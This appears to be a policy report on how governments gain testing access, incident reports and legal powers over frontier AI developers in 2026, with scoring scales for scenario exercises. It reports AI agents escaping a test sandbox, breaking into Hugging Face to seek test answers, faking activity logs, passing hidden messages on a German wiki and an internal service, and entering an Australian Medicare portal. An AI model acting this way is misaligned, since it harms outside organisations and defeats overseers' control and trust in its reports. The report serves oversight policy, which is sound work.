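Stan calls the White House's intervention a request, while Butcher calls it an order. A company can in principle decline a request, but earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Voluntary access in the United States therefore has some state power behind it, whereas the UK depends on the companies' goodwill and, in practice, on American permission.

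The interruption lasted about a month, or 8 per cent of a year, but it affected at least four new models. An exercise should therefore measure access by the share of new models that testers see before release, because counting the days lost would make the interruption look trivial.

### What access has produced

The UK institute's hacking tests show how much officials can learn when a developer cooperates. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency.

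On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these ranges, a network that its staff had given stronger security and no deliberate way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win all 12 only about once in 20 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

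The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so they measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Even so, the institute judged that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability. This gives the public a check on OpenAI's assessment from a body it doesn't run.

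The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Access can therefore help a government protect possible victims even if it can't change what the developer does. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so anyone relying on the published result learned of it only after the launch. An exercise should record the date of publication as well as the right to publish.

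Access also informs the advice ministers receive. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), the institute's directors, sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities might outgrow people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

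Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for independent checks on developers. The institute clearly has the prime minister's attention, but it is harder to tell how much of its advice depended on private access, because companies have also spoken publicly about using AI in their research.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

If governments test models only before public release, they may miss the most capable ones, because developers might never release them. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

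A model can be dangerous without being released. It can help build a more capable successor, as the UK institute's directors described, and a hostile state could steal it. It might also break into outside systems while the company is using it internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have already escaped from test environments and accessed government systems.

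An exercise can account for internal use by counting the days from a model's first use inside the company. Suppose a developer starts using a model on 1 January 2027, gives it to testers on 1 April and releases it on 15 April. The company uses the model for 90 days before the testers get it, so they have access for only 14 of the 104 days before release, or 13 per cent.

The US centre may already see some internal models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. The companies may have meant to keep these models for internal use, or the models may have been awaiting launch. A scenario writer would need better evidence to assume that the centre sees every important internal model.

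Testing every internal version would also take much more staff time. In the earlier example of staffing ratios, the UK institute had 2.5 staff-years for each major release. Testing three internal versions per release as well would leave about 0.6 staff-years for each model. A workable rule would require testing only after a trigger, such as a large jump in the company's own test results or the first use of a model to run AI research with little supervision.

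### The dispute over voluntary access

One argument for voluntary access is that the UK institute, which can't demand models, has still tested some of OpenAI's strongest ones with their safeguards off. Company engineers may also be more willing to explain a strange result to a partner than to an inspector who could fine them. Companies that share a model early have time to fix what the testers find. NIST says its agreements encourage voluntary product improvements and are flexible enough to keep up with AI progress.

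The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee replies that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The events of September 2026 support the point about access. Companies can also narrow access less visibly, for example by giving testers fewer days or restricting what they publish. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A variable that records only whether a company gives access wouldn't capture such changes.

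Letting developers choose their testers is also a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they select. That is an overstatement, because the British and American governments also run tests, though developers decide whether to take part. The federation proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. Companies would choose whether to pay the fees that fund it, so the scheme would still need some goodwill from them.

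A British law might not have prevented the loss of access in September. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a duty that applied to models released in the UK wouldn't have covered it. For models on sale in Britain, a law could have made the companies choose between the British market and the White House's wishes, and they might have delayed their British launches. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

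The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies would share less if the law required some sharing. A law could set a minimum and leave deeper cooperation voluntary, but companies might then stop at the minimum. The EU now has the power to compel access, so its experience could provide evidence. If its testers get later or shallower access to models than the UK institute does, the case for voluntary access will be stronger.

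### A five-level access scale

The scale below combines the six parts of access. A government gets the highest level whose conditions it fully meets on a given date. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Level | Access in force on that date |
|---|---|
| 1 | No listed developer gives the government's testers its new flagship models before release |
| 2 | At least one developer does |
| 3 | More than half do, and at least one removes safeguards for the testers |
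| 4 | At least four in five do, 28 days or more before release, with safeguards removed and internal records available; testers also get models in internal use and can publish their findings |
| 5 | As level 4, and officials can delay a release after a bad result |

Each score should also have a letter for the basis of the access: G for goodwill, C for a written agreement or L for law. The letter matters when a crisis begins, because a company can end 3G access whenever it chooses but would have to break the law to end 3L access. A legal power doesn't raise the level by itself, so a government with a right to every model stays at level 1 until a developer hands one over.

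Here is how the scale might apply to the UK, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as the listed developers.

| Part | 30 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Probably none | Three of five |
| Time | None | Before release, but the number of days isn't public |
| Depth | None | Safeguards off for at least OpenAI's models |
| Internal models | No public evidence of access | No public evidence of access |
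| Publication | No new pre-release results to publish | The institute publishes some results |
| Consequences | No power to delay release | No power to delay release |
| **Level** | **1** | **3G** |

The September score relies on Butcher's report that the White House told American AI companies in general to stop sharing their latest models with British officials. Stan mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI was still sharing its models, the UK should get a 2.

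For December, the restored access covers three of the five developers, and the Zero Energy tests show that at least one removes safeguards. The count of three assumes that all three companies have resumed sharing models in practice. The published tests confirm this only for OpenAI, so a coder who counts only demonstrated access would give the UK at most a 2. The public evidence does not support level 4, since three of five developers is below the four-in-five threshold.

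The choice of developers affects the score as much as any of these judgements. If the list also included three Chinese companies that don't share unreleased models with the UK, only three of eight developers would give access, and the December score would fall to 2. An exercise about Chinese open-weight models should use the longer list, even though it makes the UK institute look less successful.

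## Reporting duties and incident disclosure

A government can learn a lot about a model without testing it, because companies can report large training runs under way, the safety measures they claim to use, and incidents. These reports largely determine the government's visibility, meaning how much it knows about training, internal use and incidents, and how soon. Reports need fewer specialists than tests do, but they contain only what a company has noticed and is willing or obliged to disclose.

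### How computing thresholds work

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and to data centres with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A data centre exactly at that limit would need about 12 days at full capacity to reach the threshold for models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

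Governments count computing because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so officials can hear about a model before it exists. Large runs also need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. And for several years, more computing predictably produced more capable models. A common rule of thumb for the initial training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nine times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but just under the threshold in the American order.

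Developers then improve the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and might add another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law counts this later training, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would cross its threshold of 10²⁶. The EU's threshold refers to the "cumulative" computing used for training, but Caputo doubted in 2025 that this wording would capture the real source of a reasoning model's abilities.

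None of these model thresholds counts the computing a company uses to run a model. If a company let the same model work on a problem a hundred times longer, or ran a thousand copies and kept the best answer, the model might solve much harder problems with no change in the computing used to train it. Better software tools can have the same effect.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies to watch, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission also designate models below the threshold.

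### What the EU, California and New York require

Under the AI Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. It must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, and must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the deadline at five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

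*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reported that the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, though New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that this deadline runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened.

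| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Continuing reports | Federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | European Commission | In force |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | In force |
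| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force; the state has proposed expanding it |
| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | In force |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Amended in March 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |

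Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG reports that the state's emergency management agency administers it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the law adds audits to the reporting duties. KPMG also raises the possibility that the federal government could override all three state laws.

SB 53 covers safety claims as well as incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Normally every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are one of the few ways a government can learn about models that a company never releases.

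When companies publish commitments, outsiders can check whether they keep them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control of a model. But a company can also publish a framework and ignore it. The legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local.

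The definition of a "critical safety incident" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is narrow. It has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
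- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

If a hostile state stole the weights of the best model in California, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report the theft unless somebody was hurt.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

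Hugging Face stopped the attack and told law enforcement before publishing an account on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth part of the definition, which covers deception by a model, is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, the research organisation METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox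 and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exemption covers its test. The state may have a better argument that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, as the law requires, but that standard leaves officials a lot of room for judgement.

The EU's rules had a different gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside them because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report incidents applies to models already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business group, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, but OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible. If that is enough to exempt the breach, a provider could avoid reporting any incident in which an unreleased model did most of the damage.

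Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but the public doesn't know which authorities or when the company contacted them.

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

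The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used to reconstruct what happened next:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
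- **11 September:** Staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the flaw.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office: 54 days before OpenAI is known to have recorded it, 29 before OpenAI sent the email, and nine inside the government. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. Better monitoring by OpenAI would have shortened the 54, and the government could have shortened the nine by giving developers a staffed contact point.

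### Notification delay

Notification delay is the number of days a developer takes to tell a responsible government about an incident. An exercise should state whether the count starts when the incident happens or when the developer discovers it. Counting from discovery shows how promptly the developer reported what it knew, but only a count from the incident shows the full time officials were unaware of the danger.

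A second useful measure is the share of known incidents that the developer reported to a government before anyone made them public. Three cases from 2026 have enough public detail to try both measures. In the third, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI has filed a report on the incident with the Commission, which won't say when the report arrived.

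| Case | Delay from incident | Delay from discovery | Reported before publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 83 days | At least 29 days | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the Hugging Face incident, the models broke out between 11 and 13 July, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. If Benifei is right and the blog post was OpenAI's of 21 July, the EU found out eight to ten days later. That would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline if the law had covered the breach.

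Accounts conflict on when OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, but Reuters' sources said the company didn't know until Hugging Face published its post. OpenAI has also acknowledged seeing irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators couldn't determine what the company knew and when, because OpenAI limited their work to 18 days of activity and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

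One of the three incidents was reported before publication, and it is unknown whether the other two were. The share reported is therefore between 33 and 100 per cent, and an exercise should use that whole range. Only the Hugging Face and wiki incidents are relevant to the EU. If Benifei is right about Hugging Face, the EU share is either zero or 50 per cent, depending on the wiki incident.

Unknown incidents lead officials to overestimate the share that companies report to the government before anyone publishes them. Suppose that 100 incidents happen in a year and companies report 20 of them before publication. Journalists, victims and researchers expose another 20, and 60 stay hidden. An official who can see the confidential reports knows about 40 incidents and calculates a share of 50 per cent, although the true share is 20 per cent. The estimate is too high because the official knows about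 every reported incident but only a quarter of the unreported ones.

Members of the public may make the opposite mistake, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. If only two of the 20 reported incidents became public, an outsider would know about 22 incidents and calculate 9 per cent.

The share can also fall when a government gets better at finding incidents. If inspectors uncovered 30 of the 60 hidden incidents, the official's figure would drop from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. A scenario should therefore give both the share and the number of incidents that others discovered. For example, it could state that in 2028, listed developers told the EU AI Office about at least nine in ten known break-ins by their models within 15 days of recording them, and that outsiders discovered no more than two others.

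Late notice of an incident can change the course of a wargame. One version of the AI Futures Project's exercise has turns of one to three months. A government in that version that heard about a breach after 83 days would miss one to three turns.

### How much companies should have to report

The California office defends its narrow reading of SB 53 by saying that lawmakers didn't intend to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. There is also a practical case for this reading, because OpenAI's agents carry out billions of runs, and a small office that received a report on every odd one would struggle to find the serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats how to sort incident information as one of the state's most important early choices. It also concludes that California will have to ensure that the government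 gets enough information about serious incidents.

But a reporting duty that begins only after deaths or enormous damage comes too late to prevent the first disaster. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had found agents using an internal software service as a shared message board. OpenAI reset the board, and a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, according to Küsters. A report then would have warned officials before the agents attacked another company. Küsters suggests aviation as a model, because its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

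Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare one. It would probably miss the German wiki incident, where nothing was stolen, and the message board incident, which took place inside OpenAI's own systems. It might be better to require developers to report any case in which a model gets around a control they put in place, with a short form for minor cases and a full report for serious ones.

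California may expand its reporting duties. In November a state report recommended broader incident reporting and more transparency about the use of AI to develop AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A scenario set in December 2026 shouldn't count these proposals as duties. It also shouldn't count the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill to which one congressman hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

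Even the broadest reporting duty fails if the developer doesn't notice the incident. Outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the EU AI Office had detected them.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

Governments can also get reports from sources other than the company. According to 高, the EU AI Office had three channels for such reports by August 2026. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of the rules the office enforces. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. People who work with a provider can report wrongdoing confidentially through a separate whistleblower tool. The researchers who found the wiki could have used the first channel, while an engineer who knew a company was hiding a breach would need the third.

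California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. New York's law has no matching protection for employees.

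*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board in May might not have qualified. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they reasonably believe they are revealing a violation of the law, but agents leaving one another messages on a company's own servers may not break any law.

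## Legal powers over frontier AI developers

A whistleblower can tell officials that a developer has lost control of a model, but officials may need legal powers to get all the facts and make the company act. The EU has more of these powers over frontier developers than California, New York, South Korea or the UK, and it began using them in August 2026.

### A ladder of powers

Officials can start gently with a developer and become stricter. The table lists six steps, the EU legal basis for each, and the European Commission's known use of each step by 6 December 2026.

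| Step | Basis in the EU | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Informal dialogue with the company | Yes, since 2025 |
| Compel an answer | AI Act, Article 91 | Formal requests since 24 August 2026 |
| Inspect or test the model | Article 92 | None announced |
| Order changes | Article 93 | None announced |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Article 93, or an emergency measure | None announced |
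| Fine the company | Article 101 | None announced |

A government can have a severe power without milder ones. California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer for failing to file a report, but it gives no official the right to test a model. The US government has blocked the release of models, although no federal law gives it a general right to inspect them. An exercise should therefore record each power separately.

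### How the EU's powers work

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model, and the provider is legally required to answer. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the provider for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and anything else the company's employees can use. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the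 testers do. There is no public evidence that the UK institute has this level of access.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the expert's independence, but Lawfare points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of them have probably worked for the developers.

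The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that a company change a model or withdraw it, but a company that ignores the request risks a fine. Officials can require a company to reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A Commission without enough testers to finish an evaluation would therefore lose part of its power to order changes. If the company offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

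If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the company has broken the law.

Fines take longer. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In a wargame that covers a few months, a European team could realistically block a model, but a fine would probably arrive after the game had ended.

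The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, this maximum applies to developers that refuse to provide information or access, or ignore measures, as well as to those that breach the main rules. The official text has no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Lawfare gave one of 1 per cent. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

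The European Commission's full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 will not begin until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The first requests and what followed

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk.

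Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions to Euractiv. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

Some developers received no safety questions because the European Commission had already been in close contact with them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these informal exchanges a "first tool of choice", and the Commission plans to use its formal powers where such exchanges aren't enough. The number of formal requests is therefore a poor measure of how strict the regulator is, since it could fall either because companies had become more open or because officials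 had lost interest.

In September the Commission began to mention stronger measures, with its spokesman Thomas Regnier telling journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. On 9 October, the AI Office's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

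By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and to Anthropic about a model that had got into the systems of three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

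On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing could protect both companies from Commission fines, and may also have spared OpenAI from having to report the Hugging Face breach. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are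 testing them. If it doesn't, the Commission could be unable to punish two of the year's most alarming incidents, even with plenty of testers and the power to impose large fines. A scenario that gives a regulator the power to withdraw models should therefore state whether its powers also cover models that companies are still testing.

### California, New York and South Korea

California and New York rely mainly on developers' reports and published documents. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, by suing the developer. The grounds include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own published safety framework. The last ground makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's attorney general can bring similar cases under the RAISE Act, and an office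 in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives officials more power but sets much smaller fines. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
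|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | In force, but the government promised at least a year without fines |

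South Korea's law has the lowest maximum fine of these laws, but it would rank above both American states' laws on the power to order changes.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The state laws may not survive. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so California and New York would lose their powers only if Congress or a court took them away.

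A new federal law, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, could replace the states' powers with stronger or weaker ones. According to Kelley, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September 2026 and hoped to add the rules on containing models. In November, the technology policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

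A scenario set in 2028 should specify which powers a US federal AI law gives the federal government and which it takes from the states, not only that the law passed. If the law cancelled SB 53 and the RAISE Act and only required developers to publish a safety policy, officials would know less than before. If it left the state duties in place and let the US centre demand models for testing, the government's capacity would increase greatly.

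### The UK's plans

On 12 October 2026 the UK government announced measures that might lead to new legal duties (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI systems that escape human control. It will also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

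None of this would end the UK institute's reliance on voluntary access, or let the government order changes to a model or fine its developer. The Cabinet Office plans to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that many of the duties would fall on hospitals and utilities rather than AI companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they can't control, but they are free to ignore this advice. Narayan also said he was willing to "legislate wherever necessary", but that promise gives the government no new powers.

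A scenario writer could plausibly extend these plans to include a UK incident-reporting duty by 2028. A power to take models off the market would need a further decision that the government had not announced in October.

### What a fine is worth to a developer

As with the halt order in the wargame example, a regulator has to detect a breach and then act on it. The expected fine is therefore

$$E = p_d \times p_f \times F$$

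where $p_d$ is the probability that the regulator detects the breach, $p_f$ is the probability that it then imposes a fine, and *F* is the size of the fine.

If a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a breach and a 30 per cent chance of punishing it once detected, the company has a 6 per cent chance of being fined. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so the expected fine is at most €90 million. Under a law that caps the fine at $1 million, the expected fine is at most $60,000.

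Now suppose that breaking the rule lets the company launch a month earlier and earn an extra €100 million. If the company cares only about money, it will break either law. The EU could change this by hiring enough investigators to raise the probability of detection from 0.2 to 0.3, which would bring the expected fine to €135 million, more than the company would gain. Better detection wouldn't help under the $1 million cap, because the company would profit from the breach even if it were certain to pay the fine.

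A state could raise the expected fine by proving many violations. A hundred separate violations of SB 53 could cost a developer up to $100 million, making the expected fine $6 million at the same probabilities. That is still far below the gain from the early launch.

The €90 million is an upper limit. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and take account of any commitments the company has made. If it typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be €9 million.

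However, a company can lose much more than the fine. If a model would earn €4 billion in Europe, a 6 per cent chance that the Commission withdraws it is an expected loss of €240 million. The power to withdraw a model may therefore deter this developer more than the fine. It would have less effect on a company with few European customers, whereas the fine depends on worldwide turnover.

### Whether powers on paper amount to capacity

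One could measure capacity just by listing a government's legal powers. They are public and have clear dates, so two coders should agree on them. Powers can also influence companies without being used, as when a drug company improves a trial before applying because the FDA could reject its drug. Lawfare describes a similar effect under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission started demanding information and publishing preliminary findings, although none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

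The history of factory inspection suggests that legal powers alone are a poor measure of a government's capacity to regulate. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, but with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Someone who scored only legal powers would have missed the weakness of the earlier laws and overestimated the inspectorate.

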